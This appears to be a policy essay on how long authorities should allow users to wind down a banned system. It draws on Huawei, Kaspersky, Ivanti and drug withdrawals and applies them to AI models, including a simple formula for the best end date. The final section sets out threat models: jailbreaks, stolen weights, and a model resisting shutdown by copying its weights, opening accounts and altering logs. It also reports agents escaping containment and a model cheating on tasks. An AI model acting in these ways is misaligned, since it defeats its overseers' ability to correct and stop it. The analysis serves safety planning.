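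More than half of the projects were therefore unfinished almost six years after BIS ended its general permission for maintenance. It is unclear how much ending the permission weakened the networks, since Huawei could still issue any patch that required nothing from American suppliers. But BIS ended it long before carriers had the money to replace the equipment. An authority that cannot yet get a system out of use has good reason to keep maintenance lawful.

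An authority can also end maintenance by accident. In December 2025 and March 2026 the FCC stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and consumer routers. Under its rules, some software updates count as changes to an approved device, so the ban on new routers would also have blocked updates to routers people already owned, as DLA Piper (2026) explains. The FCC issued waivers to allow updates until early 2027, and in May 2026 it extended them until at least 1 January 2029.

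### Goods already on their way

BIS's rule of August 2020 also contained a savings clause, which protects transactions already under way when a new rule takes effect. Goods on their way to a port on 17 August to fill an actual order could continue to their destination under the old rules.

The same rule tightened controls on foreign-made products, such as computer chips, that depend on American technology. Factories that had already started making some of these products could still ship them without a new licence until 14 September. One commenter had asked for six months from the rule's earlier version in May. BIS refused, saying it had discussed the timing with many producers and no others had asked for longer.

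A savings clause is much narrower than a wind-down period because it lets particular transactions finish but allows no new ones. For a hosted AI model, it could let running tasks finish while the provider rejects new requests. The Fable 5 order had no such clause, and developers' automated work stopped halfway through. The clause would need a final cut-off, like BIS's September date, because a customer could otherwise give an AI agent an open-ended task just before the order took effect.

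### Kaspersky's two dates

Kaspersky, a Russian company, sold antivirus software to American households and businesses. The Commerce Secretary signed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) on 14 June, and the Commerce Department published it on 24 June. The determination barred Kaspersky from making new agreements with US customers from 20 July, but let it keep sending updates to existing customers until 12:00 a.m. on 29 September, 107 days after the signature.

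Commerce feared that the Russian government could order Kaspersky to spy on its customers or sabotage their computers. Antivirus software runs in the core of a computer's operating system and has access to everything on the machine. Kaspersky could use an update to install malicious code, or withhold updates from chosen customers. Commerce was most worried about these updates, but it allowed them to continue for 15 weeks.

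An immediate ban on updates to Kaspersky's antivirus software would have left every American customer without up-to-date protection at once. Antivirus software recognises malicious programs partly by their signatures, which are patterns found in programs that researchers have already examined. Criminals keep writing new ones, so the software misses more of them each week it goes without an update. Commerce had warned that Russia might expose users by delaying or withholding these signatures, and an immediate ban would have had the same effect.

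Commerce's choice was reasonable if Russia was unlikely to attack during those 15 weeks. The public determination describes what Russia could do through Kaspersky, not an attack it had already carried out that way. But announcing the end date gave Russia a reason to use its access before losing it. If Commerce had evidence that an attack was coming, it would have been safer to immediately stop the updates and tell customers to install other software.

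Users did not have to uninstall Kaspersky's software by 29 September. According to Lewis Brisbois' *BIS Issues First Ever Final Determination Against U.S. Company*, people who kept using it faced no legal penalty but did so at their own risk. The end of updates was still the practical deadline, because the software would then become steadily worse at catching malicious programs while appearing to work. Any flaws in it would also go unrepaired, even though it had full access to the computer.

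### The automatic move to UltraAV

Kaspersky arranged for its customers to move to UltraAV, an antivirus product from the American company Pango Group. It began telling them in early September but did not explain how the change would happen, according to Help Net Security's *US-based Kaspersky users startled by unexpected UltraAV installation*. Later that month, Kaspersky's software started to install UltraAV and delete itself. The change affected nearly a million American machines, according to SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines*.

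Some customers thought they had been hacked, and some were angry that nobody had asked them. One posted that they nearly had "a heart attack" when they found a program they had not downloaded (The Hacker News, 2024). Others had already bought a different antivirus product and now had two. When people asked how to remove UltraAV, Kaspersky's support staff replied that they had no guidelines for it (SecurityWeek).

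UltraAV answered that customers had received several notices in the app, by email and on Kaspersky's website, and could have cancelled beforehand (TechRadar's *US Kaspersky customers report replacement antivirus forcibly installed following ban*). Customers kept their remaining subscription time at the same price. The complaints come from online forums, so they do not show how many of the million customers objected.

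The automatic move helped the many people who ignore notices and would otherwise have had outdated protection after 29 September. But it gave a company that customers had not chosen the same deep access to their computers that Kaspersky had. It also showed that Kaspersky could put new software on a customer's machine without the customer doing anything, which was part of what Commerce had feared. Asking customers clearly on screen, and automatically moving only those who had not responded by the last week, would have kept most of the benefit and avoided much of the alarm.

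A vendor could switch a hospital's triage software to another AI model in the same way. The hospital might not notice, because the screen would look the same, but the new model could rank some children differently. An automatic replacement is much riskier there than for home antivirus software unless clinicians have tested the new model first.

### Forty-eight hours to disconnect Ivanti devices

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave users far less time when attackers were already exploiting a product. Federal agencies used devices from Ivanti to give staff remote access to their networks and to control who could connect. On 19 January 2024 CISA ordered agencies to protect the devices against newly discovered flaws, but attackers found ways around some of the protections. On 31 January CISA told agencies in *Supplemental Direction V1* to disconnect every affected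 device by 11:59 p.m. on Friday 2 February.

CISA gave federal agencies about 48 hours to disconnect their Ivanti VPN devices. *CISA orders federal agencies to disconnect Ivanti VPN instances by February 2* (Paganini, 2024) describes the order as the first of its kind from CISA. About 15 agencies had the devices, according to *Agencies must disconnect all exposed Ivanti products by Friday, cyber officials say* (Government Executive, 2024). CISA made no exception for offices that relied on remote access, but it offered technical help to agencies that could not do the work themselves.

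This was a rule about timing and did not ban Ivanti's products. An agency could reconnect a device as soon as it had completed these steps:

1. Save the device's settings and reset it to its factory state.
2. Rebuild it with a supported version of the software, then restore the settings.
3. Cancel and replace any certificates, keys and passwords that attackers might have seen.

Agencies also had to assume that attackers had taken over user accounts linked to the devices, and they had to reset those accounts' passwords twice by 1 March. An attacker with a stolen password could have returned through a device even after the agency had patched it.

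After Ivanti reported another flaw on 8 February, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2* gave agencies until 12 February to install the update on devices they had put back into service, and required them to install later security updates within 48 hours of release. CISA also warned that even a rebuilt device carried significant risk, because a skilled attacker might be able to keep access after a factory reset.

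The three cases differ most in how they treated updates.

| | Huawei equipment | Kaspersky antivirus | Ivanti devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| New business | Exports to Huawei restricted from 16 May 2019 | New agreements barred from 20 July 2024 | Not restricted |
| Updates and repairs | General permission until 13 August 2020 | Allowed until 29 September 2024 | Required before and after reconnection |
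| Existing use | Allowed by BIS, with later FCC deadlines for funded carriers | Allowed at the user's own risk | Stopped by 2 February 2024 until the agency had rebuilt the device |

### Maintaining an AI system until it stops

An AI model can also become more dangerous during a wind-down if its provider stops maintaining its safeguards. People keep finding new jailbreaks, and the provider has to notice them, adjust its filters and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. If an order let hospitals keep a model for three months while its safety team moved to other work, anyone who broke into a hospital's account during that time could look for weaknesses that nobody was fixing.

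Antivirus software is a good comparison for models that attackers want to misuse, but a weaker one for a hospital's triage model, whose accuracy on the same notes does not decline over time. The notes may change, however, for example during an outbreak of a new disease, and without monitoring the hospital might not realise that the model's scores had become unreliable.

Staff may leave before the wind-down ends. Kaspersky began laying off its American employees in July 2024, while it was still supplying updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. customers wake up to find Kaspersky antivirus sneakily replaced with UltraAV*. Those employees were not the only people behind the updates, since Kaspersky developed much of its software in Russia. An AI provider that can no longer sell a model has a similar reason to cut the team behind it, including the people who investigate misuse, who bring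 in no revenue. A long wind-down is therefore safe only if the provider keeps enough of these investigators until the last day.

BIS's distinction between repairs and improvements is harder to apply to an AI model than to a phone network. Retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests can also change how it answers harmless ones, so a hospital using it may have to test it again. A separate filter that checks requests before they reach the model is closer to a security patch, because the model stays the same. A filter can still block legitimate work, as Fable 5's new one did, so customers need to know when it changes.

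Updates are a separate problem if the authority distrusts the supplier. Keeping an already tested version, as the Pentagon could with Claude, prevents hidden changes but means going without later improvements. This is practical for a model on a closed military network, where few outsiders can attack it. A public chatbot may need new defences within hours, leaving little time for anyone else to inspect them. The authority then has to decide, as Commerce did with Kaspersky, whether the supplier or outside attackers are the greater threat.

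Reporting flaws in a withdrawn system should stay legal whether or not the authority allows updates. BIS continued to allow people to report flaws in Huawei equipment after the rest of the licence had expired, because the equipment was still in use. The same reasoning applies to AI models with published weights, which people can keep using after a withdrawal order.

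## Setting the length and conditions of a wind-down

The table lists thirteen halt orders and similar measures, sorted by how much time users initially got. "Time to the end" runs until the permission expired or the use stopped.

| Case | Ground | Time first allowed | What could continue | Extensions | Time to the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 2026 | Danger | None | Older Claude models | None | 5 hours | Access returned after 19 days |
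| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Legal basis and a data leak | None | Nothing in Italy | None | Immediate | Access returned after four weeks |
| Makena, 2023 | No proven benefit | None | Use of stock on hand | None | Immediate for new supply | Approval withdrawn |
| Ivanti devices, 2024 | Attacks under way | 48 hours | Nothing until rebuilt | None | 48 hours | Agencies could reconnect rebuilt devices |
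| Rusal, 2018 | Supplier's owner | 60 days | Existing contracts | Six | Almost 10 months | Sanctions lifted after the owner gave up control |
| Phenformin, 1977 | Danger | 90 days | General sales | None | 90 days | Limited supply planned for a few patients |
| Huawei, 2019 | Supplier | 90 days | Repairs to existing networks | Five | Almost 15 months | Much equipment still in place in 2026 |
| Kaspersky, 2024 | Supplier | 107 days | Updates for existing customers | None | 107 days | Many customers moved automatically to UltraAV |
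| Safe Harbor, 2015 | Legal basis | Almost 4 months | Transfers, though unlawful | None | Almost 4 months | New scheme in July 2016 |
| Meta, 2023 | Legal basis | 5 months for new data | Transfers to the US | None | Never ended | New legal basis after two months |
| TikTok, 2025 | Legal basis | 6 months | Transfers to China | Court stay | Not ended by mid-2026 | Court set the order aside |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Supplier's terms | 6 months | Existing military use | One, unannounced | About 7 months | Other suppliers' models took over |
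| Co-proxamol, 2005 | Danger | 6 to 12 months | Supply to existing patients | To the end of 2007 | Almost 3 years | Deaths 47% below projection |

Regulators mostly gave the shortest periods to products that attackers were exploiting or might soon exploit, and to a drug with no proven benefit. When they objected to a supplier or a legal basis, they usually allowed months. There were two exceptions. Italy's regulator gave ChatGPT no time, although the faults it found were largely legal, and British regulators gave co-proxamol the longest period of all, although the drug was dangerous.

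Authorities kept to their deadlines more often when users had alternatives. Patients on phenformin had other treatments, and Kaspersky's customers could install a rival product in an afternoon. Rusal's customers could not quickly find that much aluminium elsewhere, and rural carriers had no money to replace their Huawei equipment, so officials repeatedly postponed both deadlines. These are prominent cases from very different fields, so they suggest what an authority should consider, but not how many days a new order should allow.

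### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the main considerations fit together. Suppose that each day the system runs causes expected harm h to the people it endangers, and that a complete loss of service before any users had moved away would cause harm D per day, measured in the same unit, such as expected injuries. Users move away gradually, and the share who still depend on the system after t days is e^(−t/τ). The constant τ (tau) measures how slowly they move. After τ days, about 37% still depend on the system.

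If the authority ends all use on day T, the system will have caused harm of hT by then. Users who have not yet moved go without a system until they do, which adds harm of Dτe^(−T/τ).

Total cost = hT + Dτe^(−T/τ)

Running the system for one more day costs h and saves De^(−T/τ), the harm that the remaining users would have suffered that day. The best end date comes when the two are equal:

T = τ ln(D/h)

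If h is at least D, the best T is zero, so the system should stop immediately. The table gives the best end date, in days, for groups that move at different speeds.

| D/h | Share not yet moved at the end | τ = 20 days | τ = 60 days | τ = 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 14 | 42 | 83 |
| 5 | 20% | 32 | 97 | 193 |
| 10 | 10% | 46 | 138 | 276 |

The best shutdown date always comes before some users have moved to an alternative, because waiting for the slowest would expose everyone else to the risk for too long. If losing the service is twice as harmful as running it, the authority should shut it down when half the users have moved. Those who have not moved by then are the obvious candidates for exemptions or practical help.

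The end date depends much more on τ than on the harm estimates. Doubling τ doubles the period, but doubling D/h adds only 0.69τ, or 42 days if τ is 60 days. Moderate errors in estimating harm also add fairly little to the total harm. If the true ratio is 10 and the authority believes it is 5, it ends the wind-down after 97 days instead of 138, and total harm is only 9% above the minimum. Large errors matter more. Califano's estimates of the deaths from phenformin differed by a factor of 15. With a τ of 60 days, a difference that large would move the best end date by 162 days, provided some delay was justified at both ends of the range.

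### When the risk falls as users leave

In the model, the daily risk stays the same until the system stops. This assumption is reasonable for an AI system that criminals misuse, because they may need only one working account. It is a poor assumption for triage software that misjudges some children, because the risk falls as each hospital stops using it.

If the risk shrinks in proportion to the number of remaining users, the daily harm from running the system is he^(−t/τ), and the total harm becomes hτ + (D − h)τe^(−T/τ). If D is larger than h, the total keeps falling as T grows, so the authority should wait until every user has left; if D is smaller, it should stop the system at once. No date in between is best, because the ratio of harm to benefit is the same for the last user as for the first.

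Separate dates work better because users differ. Suppose a model serves hospitals, for which D is 10 and h is 1, and general users, for whom D is 1 and h is 3. Both groups have a τ of 60 days. For the two groups together, D is 11 and h is 4, so a single rule would let everyone continue until they had moved, and the total loss would be 240. Stopping everyone immediately would raise the loss to 660. If the authority stops general users at once and lets hospitals finish moving, the loss is 120. This works only if the authority can tell the groups apart and general users cannot get in through a hospital's account.

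Most dangerous systems probably carry both kinds of risk. If h₀ is the constant part and h₁ is the shrinking part, the best date is τ ln((D − h₁)/h₀), provided D exceeds h₀ + h₁. With a τ of 60 days and D at ten times the total risk, an even split gives 177 days, compared with 138 if all the risk were constant.

### Where the model fails

The formula should not set the shutdown date if the danger could be catastrophic or nobody has been able to estimate it, because an average daily harm describes such dangers poorly. The formula can also mislead about ordinary risks, because it assumes that users start moving on the first day, when many wait for the deadline. If nobody moves until the system stops, the total harm is hT + Dτ, and every extra day adds risk without reducing disruption.

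There is good evidence that developers often move off an AI model only after it has shut down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public GitHub code for changes that moved software off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. He estimates that 82% of these moves came after the model had shut down. The median move came 158 days after the announcement and 39 days after the shutdown. Projects with many followers were no quicker than those with none.

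Longer notice was associated with fewer late moves, although the link across 13 retirements was only suggestive (p = 0.06). Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring its models, and about 89% of moves away from them were late. OpenAI gave a full year's notice for its Assistants API, a tool for building applications, and 13% of moves were late. Notice may not explain the whole difference, because developers leaving the Assistants API had to rewrite their software rather than just change a model's name, which may have made them plan ahead.

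A late code change does not always mean that a service failed. Two coders read a sample of the late changes and found that 45% were planned work that mentioned no breakage. Some of the software was probably not in active use, and a hospital would watch its triage system more closely than a hobbyist watches a side project. But Kim also found failures that would be hard to notice. When its model was missing, one application gave the same answer every time, so "breed identification always returned 'Golden Retriever'". Triage software with that fault would give every child the same urgency score.

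### How long users take to move

Users in Kim's study took longer to switch models than the work required. The typical change was small, with a median of six added lines for software that only sent prompts to a model. Software built on a fine-tuned model (one given extra training on the customer's own examples) needed a median of 693, because that training did not carry over to the replacement. Among the late movers, 9% had switched within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. A τ of roughly 75 to 115 days would fit these shares, but much of that time must have passed before anyone started work.

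Companies that planned a switch to another model give a better idea of the work involved. Tursio sells software that answers questions about business databases and makes an average of 33 language model calls per question. When the company tried its old prompts on two newer OpenAI models, 98% and 97.3% of its tests passed, which was not good enough for a product that had to give consistent answers. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first move took a couple of months, but that the company could move in a couple of weeks after it had built a set of test questions from customers' past queries.

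Approval can restrict the choice of replacement model more than the code does. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. The company behind it has had to replace a retired model roughly every 12 months. Its internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability eliminated many models before testing and left 11 candidates. Only one of the five finalists was available in every region, and it could not process files, so the company had to adopt a second model. A hospital with strict rules about where patient records may go could easily have only one acceptable substitute, or none.

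Providers' notice periods for retiring models show what they consider workable. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". In October 2026 it nevertheless gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A halt order would presumably fall under the exception, so a customer cannot count on any of these periods if a regulator issues one. The periods reflect the cost of keeping old models running as well as what customers need.

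The EU's Data Act sets time limits for a similar task, switching between cloud services. A customer need give no more than two months' notice, and the move should then take at most 30 days, according to *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the 30-day limit is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why within 14 working days of the request and propose a longer period of up to seven months, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX. An ordinary switch can therefore take about three months from the request, and a difficult one about nine. The provider must keep the service running and secure during the move, according to *Cloud Switching Under the EU Data Act* (Greenberg Traurig).

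These periods are a useful benchmark, but legislators wrote them for customers who choose when to leave and have probably already found a new provider. Technology's Legal Edge also said it was unclear whether the rules covered AI services.

These sources suggest a τ of about 20 days for organisations that have tests and an approved substitute ready, and about 60 for those that have neither but begin promptly. Clinical approval, or hundreds of customers approaching the same few suppliers, would lengthen both periods. An authority should ask users for estimates, though users have an interest in giving long ones.

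### Whether extra time rewards careless dependence

A hospital that expects six months' grace after any halt order has less reason to pay for a fallback. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, the legal scholar Kaplow (1986) argued more generally that uncertainty about government action is much like any other business risk, and that markets usually deal with such risks better than government relief does.

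Kaplow's later paper *Transition Policy* (2003) compares such relief to government payments after floods. If the government covers half of all flood losses, neither the owners nor their insurers bear that half, so people build too much on flood plains. Similarly, the prospect of a sudden ban discourages companies from investing in products that may turn out to be harmful, and the expectation of relief weakens this deterrent. Huber (2019) cites a precedent in the US Clean Air Act, which exempted existing coal-fired power stations from rules for new ones and may have given their owners a reason to keep old plants running longer.

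Kaplow also thinks delay is usually the worst kind of relief. Exempting existing users at least keeps new ones out, and compensation lets the authority stop the harmful activity immediately. If officials want to soften a ban, he would often prefer that they apply most of it immediately rather than postpone all of it, because the last part of a restriction tends to achieve the least. This supports narrowing a system's use on the first day, even if some uses have to continue for months.

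His argument is weaker for a hospital than for an investor, because when a hospital's triage software is withdrawn, most of the harm falls on the children in the waiting room, who had no say in whether the hospital kept a fallback. Cutting off the service would punish them for the hospital's carelessness and give the hospital only an indirect reason to prepare.

Hospitals may also be unable to judge the risk, since many do not know which model is inside the software they buy. Kaplow accepts that people often misjudge risks, but he would prefer compulsory insurance to relief after the event. The equivalent here would be to require hospitals to keep a tested fallback for any AI system used in urgent care. This rule would do more to prepare hospitals than the threat of a sudden halt, but it would not help in an emergency that came before the rule was in place.

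Losing a system suddenly to a harsh deadline does not seem to make users prepare for the next one, either. Kim found 85 projects that had been through two or more retirements. They moved late 73% of the time at both the first retirement and later ones, though they fixed the problem sooner at the later ones. The sample is small, so the rate of late moves could have risen or fallen by up to 13 percentage points.

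Kaplow's conclusion also depends on the government being right. Adler's *Legal Transitions* summarises it as a claim about desirable legal changes where insurance works well. A company that prepares for a mistaken order wastes its money, and courts can disagree about whether an order is lawful, as two have over the Pentagon's order against Anthropic. Shavell argues for leniency on different grounds. When people have already acted to comply with a rule, he says, the law should change less readily and should sometimes let them carry on.

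The objection is still a good reason to limit relief. An authority can avoid rewarding carelessness by basing the period on the time a reasonably prepared user needs, not the time each applicant says it needs. Kaplow describes similar flood insurance that pays according to how high the water rose rather than how much the owner lost, so the owner still gains from every precaution. Every hospital would likewise get the same 90 days, and one that had kept a fallback could use the time to test it properly.

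### How courts delay their own rulings

Judges face a similar decision when they find a government measure unlawful but cancelling it immediately would cause trouble. In the United States, they commonly use a test from the 1993 case *Allied-Signal*. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, judges consider "the seriousness of the order's deficiencies" and "the disruptive consequences of an interim change that may itself be changed". Slottje traces the practice to a worry that a minor mistake by an agency could derail an important scheme. If the court leaves the measure in place, the agency can keep applying it while fixing the fault. Daugirdas (2018), in *Evaluating Remand Without Vacatur*, argues that leaving a measure in place is most justified when cancelling it would be particularly harmful.

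The second half of the test is useful for suspensions. A customer who leaves a suspended system and later returns has to pay for two moves, so a serious chance that the authority will lift or lose its order is a reason to let existing users wait. The model above doesn't account for the possibility of returning. The comparison is limited because the *Allied-Signal* test is for deciding whether to keep a government measure in force, whereas a wind-down keeps a private system running that the government wants to stop.

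A court can also cancel a measure but delay when that takes effect. The D.C. Circuit (2025) did this with a plan for flights over several parks. Cancelling the plan at once would have revived an older system that allowed nearly twice as many flights over two of the parks, which would have hurt the people who had just won the case. Notice & Comment reports that the judges allowed 12 months. They acknowledged that the court had often postponed such rulings without setting a standard for doing so.

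A fixed wind-down period has an advantage over an open-ended one. An opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Honeywell International Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* argues that a time limit gives the agency a reason to act promptly, while simply sending the measure back does not. The opinion also notes that lawyers rarely discuss the remedy in their main arguments, so judges learn more about the consequences if they consider timing separately afterwards. Authorities could likewise decide first whether an AI system must stop, then ask its users how quickly.

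The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, used a fixed period in 2008 in a case brought by Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi resident whose money the EU had frozen because a United Nations committee had linked him to al-Qaeda. *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008), published by the court, explains that the freeze violated his rights because nobody had told him the evidence or let him answer it. But the court kept the freeze in force for up to three months so that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, could correct the procedure. If the freeze had ended that day, Kadi could have moved the money beyond reach, and the freeze might still have proved justified.

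Kadi shows that a court can find a measure unlawful and still keep it in force for a limited time. The court did so mainly because ending the measure immediately would have caused irreversible damage. It chose not to do the same for Privacy Shield in 2020. For a dangerous AI system, concern about irreversible damage can favour stopping immediately, for instance if attackers could use the extra weeks to steal data.

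### An example of an order

Suppose an authority finds that a triage model underestimates how urgent some infants' conditions are, and that a nurse's check catches most of these errors. The authority decides on a 90-day wind-down. The order might look like this.

| Day | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provider accepts no new customers, ends every use except triage and caps each hospital's requests at their earlier level. A nurse checks every score |
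| 7 | The provider, its resellers and software vendors have told every hospital that depends on the model |
| 30 | Each hospital has named a replacement or a manual procedure and saved the old model's scores on a set of test cases |
| 60 | The replacement runs alongside the old model, and the hospital reports where the two disagree |
| 90 | Permission ends automatically, except for hospitals with an exemption |
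| 120 | All exemptions end, and so does the period for retrieving data |

Providers already know how to close a service to new users first. According to OpenAI, it began ending self-service fine-tuning in May 2026 by closing it to organisations that had never used it. In July it also closed it to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can create new fine-tuned models until January 2027 and run their existing ones until the underlying model retires. The July step is worth copying because it removes dormant accounts that an attacker might take over and affects hardly anyone.

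Monitoring should look for users who may not know about the withdrawal, as well as for misuse. Anthropic lets customers export a record of their usage by model and by access key, which would help a hospital find software it had forgotten was using the model. Anthropic emails retirement notices only to customers with active use on its own platform, so customers who use a cloud company have to check the dates themselves. Kim found developers who learned of a retirement from an error message, and he suggests sending warnings with the model's answers so that they reach the running software. An authority could also have the provider switch the model off for an hour at an announced time. This would reveal users who had been missed while there was still time to help them, and hospitals would find out whether their software failed visibly.

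Milestones are the main way to keep users from waiting until the deadline. A hospital that has named no replacement by day 30 could lose access for its less urgent work, or have to accept help from the authority. Cutting off the hospital's access entirely would hurt patients, so the early penalties should fall on its managers and budget. Milestones also help the authority estimate τ. If only a tenth of the hospitals have a replacement running by day 60, the end date is probably too early, and the authority can see this a month in advance.

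### Exemptions, expiry and extensions

Exemptions should be for urgent uses with no workable fallback, and should have their own fixed end date. Revesz and Westfahl Kong (2011), in *Regulatory Change and Optimal Transition Relief*, argue that officials should choose a rule and its exceptions together. A very strict rule for newcomers with generous relief for existing users can achieve less than a milder rule with fewer exceptions. In the case of the triage model, an authority that expects to exempt most hospitals might do better to drop the ban and require nurse checks everywhere.

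Who sets the terms of a wind-down also matters. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, observe that scholars have concentrated on when relief is justified and largely ignored which institution should grant it. The authority that issued the order knows the danger best but may be reluctant to weaken its own decision, while a health ministry knows more about hospitals. A sensible division would have the ministry rank hospitals by need and the authority decide how much total risk to accept.

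Permission to keep running the system should expire automatically, so that the system stops unless someone decides to extend it. A firm date also seems to prompt developers to act. In the week after three of Anthropic's retirements, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week beforehand. Google, by contrast, moved the shutdown of its Gemini 2.0 Flash models from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and Kim found that developers left at a steady rate of 23 to 29 moves a week from February to July, with no rush at either date. He could not tell whether this was because the date was movable or because Google had switched the models off gradually.

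A complete ban on extensions would be risky because the authority may have badly underestimated how long users need. The authority could instead allow one extension, announced at least 30 days before the deadline and limited to users who had met their milestones but were delayed by something outside their control, such as a late security approval. These limits would reduce the disadvantage to users who moved on time.

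### Tapering use before the end

Sometimes people need to reduce their use gradually. In October 2025 the chatbot company Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its AI characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks, according to a company statement in Fortune (2025). The company acted partly in response to regulators, but it was not under a halt order.

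KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that the company chose a slow reduction after consulting experts on teenagers' online safety. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, still feared that some children might harm themselves when they lost their chatbots, and asked the state to issue a public warning. One 14-year-old user had become despondent after his mother took away his phone. After his death, she interpreted his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. The conversations that worried regulators had also made stopping dangerous. A taper reduces both problems, but it leaves the most attached users exposed for longest, and two hours a day still allows a lot of conversation.

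Hospitals could taper their use of the model for a different reason, to let nurses regain the practice that a manual fallback needs. Nurses could sort patients by hand on one shift a week, then two, then most shifts. Before the model was gone, the hospital would also learn how many extra staff it needed.

### Retrieving data and paying for the move

Users need a record of the old model's answers as well as a copy of their files. Casey and colleagues used their retiring model as the benchmark for acceptable quality, which made it easier to judge replacements. A hospital that has not saved the old model's answers before the last day loses that benchmark. According to the text on DATUREX, the Data Act guarantees at least 30 days for retrieving data after a switch, and an order can allow retrieval even after the model has stopped. A fine-tuned model is harder to preserve because the provider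 usually keeps it, but the customer can at least take the examples used to train it.

The simplest rule on cost is that a provider whose fault led to the order should pay for notices, data export and reasonable help with moving. The Data Act partly does this. From 12 January 2027, it will generally bar cloud providers from charging customers for switching or extracting data, according to Kennedys' *From hitch to switch*. That does not mean the old provider must pay for a hospital's testing and training, which may cost far more. A provider that has just lost its main product may have no money, so the authority should secure any payment before the provider's staff and revenue disappear.

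Public money can shorten the wind-down, and it is easier to justify for urgent services than for recruitment software. Paying for extra triage nurses reduces the harm of losing the model, and paying for a shared set of test cases lets every hospital move faster. Either may be better than accepting another month of risk. But the money has to arrive early, unlike in the US programme for replacing Huawei equipment, which was underfunded for years.

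## Emergency shutdown of frontier models

A 90-day wind-down suits a triage model whose errors a nurse can catch. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can create dangers that nobody can estimate, and an authority may want it shut down within the hour. Depending on the kind of emergency, an immediate shutdown might prevent a disaster or might take the model away from everyone except the people misusing it.

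### Four kinds of emergency

| Emergency | Who gains from another day | What to stop first | Whether users can safely have more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can bypass the safeguards | Attackers with accounts | Dangerous abilities, for the general public | Yes, if the bypass is narrow or stricter filters work |
| Thieves have stolen the weights | Hardly anyone, since the thieves have their copy | Access to the servers that store the weights | Usually |
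| The model makes harmful errors at scale | Nobody | Uses in which an unchecked error could injure someone | Often, if they know about the errors |
| The model acts against its operators | The model | Agents with passwords or access to other systems | Rarely |

People will probably always find ways round a model's safeguards, so a bypass alone is a poor reason to shut a model down. In its June statement, Anthropic distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which extract some forbidden help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which extract a wide range of it. It said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that universal ones would probably appear eventually. Anthropic benefits from a high threshold for shutdown, but a rule that stopped a model after any narrow jailbreak would leave no frontier model running. A few days' delay is reasonable after a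 narrow jailbreak, because the provider can block the technique and watch for repeats. If a universal jailbreak gives access to help with biological weapons, each day of delay gives every attacker with an account another chance to use it, and announcing an end date would encourage them to hurry.

Switching off the provider's service does very little about stolen weights, because the thief can run the copy on other computers, where the provider cannot filter requests or close accounts. Customers would lose the model, which could even help the thief if security teams were using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

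A partial halt can still make sense after a theft. If the thief is still copying files, the provider should disconnect the servers that store the weights, even if this interrupts the service for a few hours. A stolen model can also help attackers defeat other models' safeguards. *Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical incident in which attackers use a leaked model to develop techniques that get past another company's filters.

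Some researchers would put the off switch in the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with valid authorisation, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). This could stop someone running a stolen model on such chips, but not on chips made before any such rule took effect.

A model can also do widespread harm by mistake. For example, an update might make it overlook signs of sepsis in every hospital that uses it. Attackers gain little from learning about such a fault, so the authority can announce it immediately and hospitals can start checking the model's scores within the hour. The quickest repair is often to return to the previous version, although *Deployment Corrections* notes that a developer may have to pull earlier versions too if it is unclear whether they have the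 same fault. Uses in which an unchecked error could kill someone should stop the same day. For other uses, an orderly move away from the model over several weeks may do less harm than an immediate stop.

Delay is most dangerous when the model itself is acting against its operators. Unlike a drug, an AI agent that reads email or the news might learn the date on which it will be switched off. Until then, it would keep its computing power, its passwords and the trust of the people it worked for, and it could copy its weights elsewhere, open new accounts or hide what it had done. Usage caps and monitoring would also protect people less than in an ordinary wind-down, because they rely on records that the model might be able to alter. The authority should therefore stop such a model before announcing the order.

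In July 2026, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Lesser misbehaviour does not justify a general shutdown. If a model cheats on one coding task, for example, its operator can usually deal with that without outside help. Attempts to avoid shutdown or collect passwords are much more serious.

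In the first few hours, officials may not know what kind of emergency they face. If a password has been stolen, for example, either a human intruder or the model could have taken it. Officials can prepare for the worse possibility by stopping agents and saving the activity logs, then decide later that day whether to stop simpler uses of the model.

### The case for stopping immediately

The argument for a shutdown with no wind-down period has five premises:

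1. The model could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
2. Each further day of operation noticeably increases the chance of one.
3. Switching the model off would remove most of that extra risk.
4. No narrower measure would work as quickly and reliably.
5. A sudden stop would do less harm than the extra risk, and people could recover from most of it.

If all five are true, any delay is hard to defend. The argument for immediate shutdown fails for stolen weights, because switching off the service leaves the thief's copy running. It is usually weak for errors, because a human check or an older version may remove the danger just as fast. It is strongest for a model acting against its operators, because a narrower restriction would require the developer to know what the model was doing, and the developer might not.

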